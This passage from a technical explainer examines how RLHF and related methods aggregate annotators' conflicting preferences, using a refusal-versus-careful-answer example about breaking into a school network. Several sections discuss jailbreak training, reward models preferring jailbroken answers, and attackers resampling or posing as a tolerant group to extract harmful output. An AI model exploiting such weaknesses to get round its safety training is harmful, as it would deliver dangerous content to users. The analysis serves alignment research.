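The Borda winner's probability grows by the largest factor, but it may not become the most probable answer. The result also covers only answers that appear in the comparisons. Probability can still shift to other answers, as it did in the experiments on likelihood displacement.

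### Five annotators, three answers

Suppose five annotators judge answers to the school-network question. Three rank a refusal first, then a careful answer that explains the security settings without saying how to disable them, then the harmful break-in advice. The other two rank the careful answer first, the break-in advice second and the refusal last.

If the data compare only the refusal with the careful answer, the refusal wins 60% of the time. The fitted rewards reproduce that rate exactly, and the refusal's reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

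When the harmful answer is added and all three pairs are compared equally often, the refusal has an average win rate of 0.6 against the other two answers, the careful answer 0.7 and the harmful one 0.2. Solving the equations gives the careful answer a reward about 0.31 higher than the refusal's. If the harmful answer's reward is set to zero, the refusal's is 1.24 and the careful answer's is 1.55.

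| Contest | Annotators preferring the first answer | Probability under the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal against careful answer | 60% | 42% |
| Refusal against harmful answer | 60% | 78% |
| Careful answer against harmful answer | 100% | 82% |

The fit gives each answer the right total, although all three fitted probabilities are wrong. In the careful answer's overall reward, its unanimous win over the harmful answer outweighs its narrow loss to the refusal. The refusal is still the Condorcet winner, since a majority prefers it to each of the others.

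The effect on a trained model can be large. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on the two-answer data multiplies the odds of a refusal over a careful answer by about 58, while training on the three-answer data divides them by about 21. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to refuse as to give the careful answer, a model trained on the three-answer data would still be about five times as likely to refuse.

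*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) contains an example with the same structure, in which five people rank three colours. Three put blue first, but red wins under the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Applying this to refusals is an inference from the theorem. None of the safety experiments described so far kept the annotators' rankings fixed while changing which answers were compared.

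Whether the switch is bad depends on what the training is for. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrow majority, and here the careful answer is nobody's last choice. Critics often say the rule also rewards blandness. It also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so an answer that is mildly convenient for many annotators can beat one that spares a few of them severe harm.

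### The choice of pairs

Which answers the added pairs compare matters more than whether they include a harmful answer. If the harmful answer is compared only with the refusal, the refusal's reward stays 0.41 above the careful answer's, because the rewards can fit both kinds of comparison exactly. The ranking reverses because of pairs that compare the careful answer with the harmful one. If these pairs are a third as common as each of the other two kinds, the refusal and the careful answer tie. The careful answer leads by 0.31 if they are equally common and by 0.51 if they are twice as common. As their number grows without limit, its lead approaches $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

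All five annotators agree with every label in those added pairs, so a developer could reasonably regard the pairs as uncontroversial. Adding them would still determine the outcome of a dispute about two other answers.

None of this would happen if the annotators' choices fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition for an exact fit, which is that the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the example they do not, because the refusal's log-odds against the careful answer are 0.41, the careful answer's against the harmful one are infinite, and the harmful answer's against the refusal are −0.41. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit the model exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution the answers come from.

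The independence condition in the Borda theorem is hard to meet in safety data, where developers often build each pair deliberately. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that without this condition, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the annotators' shares, with each pair's error weighted by how often the pair appears. Borda scores then no longer determine the ranking in general, but frequent comparisons still have more influence. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar example in which majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, and the answer that reward learning selects depends on which comparisons the dataset includes.

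### Labels from developers count as votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest thinking of each comparison as a vote for one answer over another. On that view, a developer who labels pairs automatically also votes, once for each pair.

Suppose each of the five annotators labels each of the three pairs once, giving 15 labels, and the developer adds automatic pairs that mark the refusal as better than the harmful answer. Ten of these bring the refusal level with the careful answer, and an eleventh puts it ahead. This restores the majority's favourite, even though none of the added pairs contains the careful answer. Adding pairs that mark the careful answer as better than the harmful one would instead have widened the careful answer's lead.

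In some datasets the developer casts all the votes. If one model or instruction produces every preferred answer and another produces every rejected one, independently, Pukdee and colleagues show that the labels fit Bradley–Terry exactly, with reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities with which the "good" and "bad" sources write the answer. If the good source gives a certain refusal 40% of the time and the bad source gives it 2% of the time, its reward is $\log 20$, or about 3. A careful answer that both give 10% of the time gets zero. Nobody's opinion of the two answers enters the calculation. Pairs that set a safe model's answers against an unsafe model's come close to this case.

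Annotators can also vote strategically. In the three-answer example, suppose two of the three people who favour refusing falsely rank the harmful answer above the careful one. The careful answer's average win rate drops to 0.5, and the refusal wins again with 0.6. If all three do it, the harmful answer also overtakes the careful one. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this less pressing than in an election because there are so many possible answers and the result is a scoring rule rather than a single winner.

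The closest published link between Borda aggregation and jailbreaks is a study of pooled labels by Siththaranjan and colleagues. In their dataset, people labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on pairs of answers to the same jailbreak prompt, one safe and one jailbroken.

| Training labels | Jailbroken answer preferred | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
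|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model receives no information about which question an annotator was answering, so a jailbroken answer can be helpful enough to score higher than a safe one. The researchers attribute this to Borda aggregation. The experiment supports that explanation but does not rule out others, because the two halves of the data differ in more than the labelling question. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

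One remedy is to predict a range of rewards for each answer and score the answer by the low end of that range. An answer rated highly under one group of labels but poorly under the other then gets a low score. The better of two versions scored the jailbroken answer higher 13.4% of the time, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness.

### Near-duplicates

Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to express the same few answers in many wordings. The Borda rule scores a response by comparing it with every alternative, and it counts each wording as a separate alternative.

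If we add a lightly reworded copy of the harmful answer to the example and again compare all pairs equally often, the careful answer's lead over the refusal grows from 0.31 to 0.76, because it is now unanimously preferred to two harmful answers. Adding copies of the refusal has the opposite effect. With three wordings of the refusal, the refusal and the careful answer tie, and with four the refusal leads. A developer who collects many stock refusals may therefore favour refusing without intending to.

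Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer changes the learned rewards as little as one likes, and gives the copy nearly the same reward as the original. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test and that a weighted loss passes it:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

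The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to $y$ than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates split one region of that space, so together they count about as much as a single answer. In the example, suppose the refusal and the careful answer each have a weight of 1/3, and the harmful answer and its copy each have 1/6. If we ignore the small penalty term, the careful answer's lead returns to 0.31. The weighted loss removes the effect of the copy but not the effect of the original harmful answer.

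Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training on the original data gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward, but after near-duplicates were added, descriptions about art ranked highest. The weighted loss gave roughly the same averages with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers built this case to illustrate the problem and say it isn't evidence of how common near-duplicates are in practice.

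The weights could cause a separate problem for safety data. The guarantee assumes that annotators' rewards change gradually with distance in the chosen space. A hard negative, such as a refusal that leaks one working step, may be very close in wording to a clean refusal but much worse. The weighted loss would treat the two as near-duplicates and reduce the influence of the comparison between them, which is the comparison that teaches the model not to leak. This is an inference from the formula, since the Paris case did not involve safety. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the method replaces the search for duplicates with a decision about which answers count as close.

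### Majority votes instead of shares

Some developers collect several opinions on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues say is common in prominent systems. Every share $P(y\succ z)$ then becomes 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score on the new labels is the number of other answers it defeats, and ranking by that number is the Copeland rule.

In the example, the refusal beats both other answers and the careful answer beats the harmful one, so the refusal ranks first. Adding more harmful answers cannot move it from first place unless a majority prefers one of them to the refusal. These labels are perfectly consistent, so the rewards have no finite optimum without a penalty on their size.

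The rule protects the refusal by giving the minority no weight. A 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote, so the two annotators who ranked the refusal last have no influence on its final position. The rule would protect a harmful answer equally well if three of the five preferred it. It also gives no clear winner when majority preferences form a cycle, a case for which maximal lotteries offer a randomised solution.

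### New prompts

Much of adversarial training adds new prompts rather than new answers to existing prompts. With free rewards, a new prompt doesn't affect the ranking for an old one, because the loss is a sum over prompts and each prompt's rewards appear only in its own terms. For example, changing the labels for a short story that disguises the school-network question would not change the ranking for the plain question.

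A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and adversarial training relies on that. Learning to refuse the story is supposed to help the model refuse other disguised requests. Dai and Fleisig identify this need to generalize as a basic difference from an election, because a reward function must also score answers that no annotator has seen. But shared weights can also carry mistakes from one prompt to others.

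In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of an answer's features, with the same weights for all answers. For Bradley–Terry and a broad family of other convex losses, they construct cases in which the learned reward ranks one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other.

A numerical version of their construction has six answers with two features each. Two thirds of the annotators weight the features 1 and 4, and the rest weight them −1 and 0. All 15 pairs appear equally often, and each annotator labels them according to their own scores.

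| Answer | Features | Score for two thirds | Score for one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the fitted weights are about 0.42 and 0.09, which put $c'$ below $c$. The annotators disagree about the other 14 pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. The features of $c$ and $c'$ hardly differ, so ranking them wrongly costs only about 0.02 more than a tie. (The weights 1 and 4 correct a slip in the original proof. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, mention a wrong value there and note that the theorem still holds.)

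The reversal can happen even when every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Suppose $c$ and $c'$ are the only two answers to one prompt. A reward fitted to that prompt alone ranks them correctly. Suppose we then add a second prompt whose answers have the features of $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the same split of opinion and ten times as many comparisons for each pair. The fitted weights become about 0.44 and 0.04, and the reward reverses the first prompt's unanimous preference. A large batch of adversarial prompts could in principle reverse the preferences in an older, smaller set of safety labels in the same way.

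Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the effect to limits on the size of the reward model's weights. Disagreement among annotators keeps the weights small by penalising large reward differences in either direction, and training uses these limited weights to fit the comparisons that are most frequent or involve the largest feature differences. They prove that more flexible rewards can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Under some further assumptions, linear rewards do respect unanimity if the comparisons all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space. Safety data concentrated on a few kinds of attack would be far from meeting these conditions.

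They also treat written principles, instead of people, as the voters. Many annotators rarely agree completely, but three or four principles could easily all favor the same answer. The theorem would then allow a less helpful and more toxic answer to receive the higher reward.

Switching to majority labels does not solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule using only the majority's choices can violate unanimous preferences, and they design a modified Copeland rule that also enforces those preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues add a small correction to each answer's linear reward during fitting and penalise the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, this method produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary linear Bradley–Terry training.

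Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to distinguish answers that people judge differently, and the other from disagreements that no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more conflicting comparisons. In their experiments, the total avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. They also extend the analysis to DPO.

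These proofs do not cover a large language model whose features change during training. None of these papers tests whether adversarial prompts cause such a model to reverse unanimous safety judgements. A developer could check by setting aside pairs on which every annotator agreed and counting how many the model ranks wrongly before and after adding the adversarial prompts.

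## Is training against an adversary itself a way of aggregating preferences?

Training against an adversary aggregates preferences only when the adversary controls something that annotators disagree about. A jailbreak search controls the prompt and leaves every preference label unchanged, so it does not resolve disagreements between annotators. Two other families of methods use the same minimax notation but let the adversary choose a rival answer or a group of annotators, and these methods determine whose preferences prevail.

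### Prompts, answers and groups

In jailbreak training, the attack picks a change $\delta$ to the prompt:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\ x+\delta,\ y_w,\ y_l)\Big]$$

The attack doesn't change which answer counts as preferred. If annotators split 3–2 over which answer is better, the method used to pool their votes has already settled the split, and a stronger attack only trains the model to stick to the result when attacked.

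In Nash learning from human feedback, the adversary is a second model $\pi'$ that answers the same prompt:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi'), \qquad P(\pi\succ\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

As before, $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The trained model must give answers that would not lose a vote among annotators to any answer a rival could give.

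In max-min methods, the adversary picks a group of annotators $g$, each group having its own reward $r_g$:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The term "self-play" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for both jailbreak games and Nash learning. In Self-RedTeam, one player writes attacks and the other answers them, whereas both players write answers in Nash learning.

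### Why Nash learning gives a maximal lottery

Define the margin of one answer over another as $M(y,y') = P(y\succ y') - P(y'\succ y)$, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 vote. Since the two shares add up to one,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi') = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\pi'}\big[M(y,y')\big]$$

so the model with the best worst-case win rate also has the best worst-case margin. Either player can copy the other, which means that neither can guarantee itself a positive margin. At equilibrium, the model's expected margin against every rival is therefore zero or better, and a distribution over answers with that property is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the connection. Halpern and colleagues specify that the two coincide for a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no KL penalty.

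If one answer is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability, because any mixture that included another answer would lose to the Condorcet winner on average. In the example with five annotators, the refusal beats the careful answer 3–2, so a Nash-trained model always refuses. Adding the harmful break-in advice made Bradley–Terry training rank the careful answer first, but the Nash-trained model still always refuses, because the refusal also beats the break-in advice 3–2.

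*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* explains that its preference model takes both answers as input together. Given enough examples of each pair, how often a pair appears in the data therefore doesn't change the share of people the model should predict for each answer. A reward model has to fit all the pairs with one score per answer, so those frequencies can affect its scores.

An added answer can still change the outcome by creating a cycle. Suppose a developer adds a friendlier refusal that leaks one working step. One of the three annotators who favour refusing likes it best, and the other two rank it third, just above the break-in advice. The remaining two annotators rank it second, behind the careful answer. The leaky refusal now beats the clean one 3–2, the clean one beats the careful answer 3–2, and the careful answer beats the leaky one 4–1. In a three-way cycle, the lottery picks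 each answer with probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so the model gives the clean refusal 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. An attacker who asked ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing the leaked step at least once.

### The effect of the KL penalty

In practice, training approaches the equilibrium by sampling. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* draws one answer from the current model and another from an opponent, and rewards the current model with the predicted probability that people prefer its answer. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one. A KL penalty keeps both players near the reference model and makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players favour better options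 without always choosing the best one. Solving for one player's best reply gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,P(y\succ\pi^*)\Big)$$

This is the ideal model from DPO's derivation, with an answer's win rate against the model itself as the reward.

The penalty partly undoes the protection against added answers. If the reference model gives the refusal, the careful answer and the break-in advice equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, their equilibrium probabilities are about 64%, 31% and 5%. When $\beta$ is above about 0.43, the careful answer becomes more probable than the refusal. This happens because a heavily penalised model stays close to the reference model, so each answer's win rate against the penalised model is close to a Borda score with the reference model as the candidate distribution.

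### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort annotators into clusters by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refitting the reward models, and repeating. At each step of training the language model, they find the cluster with the lowest average reward and update the language model in that cluster's favour.

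Applying this to the school-network question requires utilities, not just rankings. Assume that the refusal, the careful answer and the harmful answer are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to the three annotators, and 0, 1 and 0.3 to the other two. Both groups prefer the careful answer to the harmful one, so the best mixture leaves the harmful one out. If the model refuses with probability $p$, the larger group's expected utility is $0.6+0.4p$ and the smaller group's is $1-p$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p = 2/7$. Ignoring the KL penalty, the model then gives the careful answer about 71% of the time and refuses about 29%, and both groups have an expected utility of about 0.71.

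Chakraborty and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices 70.4% of the time when the two annotator groups were equal in size, but only 42.0% when the majority was ten times as large. A language model trained with a single reward on the 10:1 data beat the original model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's. The max-min model won 57.5% and 60.0%. However, the max-min run appears to have used equal groups, and the single-reward model trained on equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0%, so the gain from the max-min rule itself is smaller. The test used 50 prompts.

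The most serious objection is that a tiny group can change the result, because the max-min objective doesn't depend on group size. If we add a third group, perhaps one annotator in a thousand, that values the break-in advice at 1 and everything else at 0, the best max-min mixture gives the break-in advice 44% of the time. A developer could respond by forbidding harmful answers before aggregating preferences, as SafeDPO does. But someone then has to decide which answers to forbid and which groups to count, and those decisions matter more than the aggregation rule.

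Groups can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three annotators who favour refusing pretended that the careful answer was worthless to them, the model would split evenly between refusing and giving the careful answer. Their true utility would rise from 0.71 to 0.80, while the other group's would fall to 0.50.

When rewards are learned from comparisons, adding a constant to all of a group's rewards does not change the group's predicted choices, but it can also change what max-min training produces. For example, adding 0.5 to all the larger group's rewards would leave the smaller group worse off than the larger one under every mixture, so the model would give only the careful answer. Max-min training therefore needs an agreed way to put the groups' rewards on one scale.

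It also needs more information about each person. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views, since both produce a 50–50 vote. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under some conditions.

### Losses instead of utilities

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid comparing rewards by letting the adversary put weights $\alpha_g$ on the groups' DPO losses:

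$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\ \mathcal{D}_g), \qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\alpha_g = 1$$

GRPO shifts weight towards groups with a high accumulated loss. (It is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which has the same abbreviation.) On survey data about global opinions, it improved results for the worst-performing groups.

A DPO loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the missing zero point no longer matters. But the loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's labels, not how badly it serves the group. Suppose one group labels its pairs at random. Its expected loss can't fall below $\log 2$, which is the untrained model's loss on every group. By the worst-case standard, no amount of training would improve on the untrained model. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative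 and reduce average performance, and they offer a version that balances the worst case against the average.

They also add the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. The adversary then mostly determines where training effort goes. It forces a compromise between groups only to the extent that their answers depend on the same model weights.

No group labels are necessary in the method of Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Their adversary chooses a whole data distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $Q_0$:

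$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q,\,Q_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(z;\theta)\big]$$

Each example $z$ contains a prompt, two answers and a label. The adversary can only reweight existing examples if $D$ is the KL divergence, but it can also alter them if $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on labels from one reward model and tested them on different reward objectives. The KL and Wasserstein versions both did better than plain DPO. The adversary selects for high loss whatever the cause, so it may emphasise a minority's sincere labels, a difficult prompt or a labelling mistake.

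### How much welfare can a rule lose?

The rules discussed so far can also be compared by the average utility they deliver. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited in number, and that each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

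$$P_i(y\succ y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y)-u_i(y')]\big)$$

A higher $\eta$ means more consistent choices. They treat each prompt separately and let the model adopt any distribution of answers. Without a KL constraint, the worst-case distortion of Nash learning is

$$D_\eta = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Borda's distortion is at most $D_\eta^2$, and at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. At $\eta = 5$, an annotator facing the largest possible difference in utility picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. At this value of $\eta$, Nash learning guarantees at least 39% of the best average utility, while the upper bound for Borda guarantees only 16%.

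The proof for Nash learning is short. At equilibrium, the model wins at least half of its contests against every rival, including the one that maximises average utility. The sigmoid is curved, but for utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound holds:

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \ \le\ \eta\,(L\,u-\ell\,v), \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}$$

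Let $u$ be an annotator's utility from the Nash model's answer and $v$ the same annotator's utility from the rival's. Averaging $u$ and $v$ over annotators and answers gives the two models' average utilities. The left side of the inequality averages to at least zero, so the rival's average utility is at most $L/\ell = D_\eta$ times the Nash model's.

Inconsistent choices help because they reflect how strong preferences are. With the utilities assumed above and $\eta = 3$, the three annotators who slightly prefer the refusal still pick the careful answer about 23% of the time, while the other two pick the refusal only 5% of the time. The refusal's share falls to 48%, and Nash learning switches to the careful answer, which has the higher average utility (0.76 against 0.6). At $\eta = 4$, choices are more consistent and the refusal wins again. If choices were perfectly consistent, no finite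 bound would hold for Borda or for any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner.

With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee distortion below $D_\eta$. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority cares greatly about one answer, while everyone else slightly prefers every other answer to it. They balance the group sizes so that every pair of answers ties. The minority's favourite has $D_\eta$ times the average utility of the other answers, but no rule can identify it from the votes.

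With a KL constraint, Nash learning keeps the same bound, but the worst case for reward-based training, including DPO, grows exponentially with $\eta$. That worst case is unbounded if the two answers in each pair are drawn jointly rather than independently. Safety datasets often contain pairs drawn this way, so the result applies to them more directly than the better-known Borda bound. These are worst cases, though, and in the five-annotator example with consistent choices, Borda selects the answer with the highest average utility while Nash learning doesn't.

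The bounds also count only the utilities of the people who make the comparisons. The interests of others, such as a school whose network someone breaks into, count only if annotators care about them.

### Proportional shares

Nash learning can leave a large minority with no influence on the model's answers. If 51% of annotators prefer a refusal to the careful answer, the model always refuses; at 49%, it never does. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider this a failure of representation and want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best.

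Their rule begins with the lowest win rate of each answer:

$$u(y) = \min_{y'\ne y}P(y\succ y'), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z}u(z)}$$

People whose favourite is $y$ vote for it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed $u(y)$. In the five-annotator example, the lowest win rates are 0.6 for the refusal, 0.4 for the careful answer and 0 for the break-in advice. The model therefore refuses 60% of the time and gives the careful answer 40% of the time, whether or not the comparisons include the break-in advice.

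The match isn't always exact, because pairwise votes don't determine people's first choices. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and nobody ranks B first. If the rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B, every vote would still be a tie, but half the annotators would rank B first. The rule gives each answer a third in both cases.

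Here are the results of the different rules for the example, ignoring KL penalties:

| Rule | Model's answers | Utility for the three | Utility for the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Careful | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Nash learning | Refusal | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Max-min | 29% refusal, 71% careful | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Proportional | 60% refusal, 40% careful | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

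Under the proportional rule, a group that makes up a share $w$ of annotators can't raise its favourite's probability above $(w+1)/2$ by misreporting, and in this example neither group can raise it at all. But adding duplicates or near-duplicates of a response can raise their combined probability. If an identical copy of the refusal is added and annotators choose between the two at random, each refusal has a lowest win rate of 0.5, and their combined probability rises from 60% to 71%. Exact copies don't affect Nash learning, although Halpern and colleagues note that approximate ones can.

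Kim and colleagues prove that proportionality is also incompatible with always choosing the Condorcet winner, and they provide an adjustable setting that moves gradually from one to the other. In a test on film rankings, the proportional rule's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 77% for Nash learning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proportional rule represented groups that preferred different writing styles better than DPO did, but made little difference for groups with different levels of expertise.

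Proportionality has a drawback for safety. If a tenth of annotators really liked the break-in advice best, a proportional model would give it about a tenth of the time, and a user who kept asking would soon get it.

### Different answers for different groups

A model that knows which group a user belongs to may not need a compromise. In the example, it could refuse the three users and give the other two the careful answer, for an average utility of 1. The bound $D_\eta$ for Nash learning covers the whole population, and a subgroup can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups with a method called GLHF, which achieves the same bound for every group on a list chosen in advance, even when groups overlap.

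GLHF keeps a separate distribution of answers for each group. Each comparison a person makes updates the distributions of all their groups, and a user receives a weighted mixture of their own groups' distributions. Within each group, no single fixed distribution would then do much better in a vote. Max-min training only raises the lowest score, whereas GLHF requires the model to serve every group about as well as a distribution chosen for that group alone.

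Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person in training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing a coffee largely at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left some groups worse off than no training. On answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing sixteen characters, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with Nash learning.

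The method requires knowing each user's group both during and after training. In a safety setting, an attacker would therefore have a reason to pose as a member of the group most tolerant of harmful answers.

### What does a single judge aggregate?

In AdvGame, one judge model compares every pair of answers, so $P(y\succ y')$ describes that judge's verdicts instead of a population's. The game therefore has no disagreement between people to resolve. Its equilibrium describes how to satisfy the judge under attack, and the same is true of games that use a single classifier.

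The judge's instructions can still settle a dispute without a vote. AdvGame's judge scores a good redirection above a flat refusal. The careful answer to the school-network question is such a redirection, so the judge would score it above a refusal, in line with the two annotators rather than the three.

Switching to Nash learning wouldn't fix this on its own. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* suggests starting the preference model from a language model prompted to compare answers, then refining it with human preferences. If a developer skipped the refinement, the result would be the maximal lottery of one model's opinions. The rule aggregates people's preferences only if it takes their separate votes as input.

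### Combining attacks with a rule

No published method appears to combine a jailbreak search with a deliberately chosen rule for resolving disagreement between annotators. Xu and colleagues come closest, since their adversary can change the mix of prompts and labels together. But it stays near the training data and doesn't search for inputs that break the model, and their tests measure general preferences instead of resistance to jailbreaks. WARDEN combines an attack on the prompt's embeddings with worst-case weights of the same KL type, but those weights apply to harmful prompts, and its training data don't record disagreement between annotators.

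Written down, a combination with the max-min rule is simple:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x+\delta)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

The model receives the disguised request $x+\delta$, but each group's reward scores the answer as a reply to the original request $x$. Whether an attack succeeds now depends on the group. The worst outcome is the break-in advice for the three annotators who favour refusing, and a refusal for the other two. When those two are the worse-off group, the attack would search for disguises that make the model refuse.
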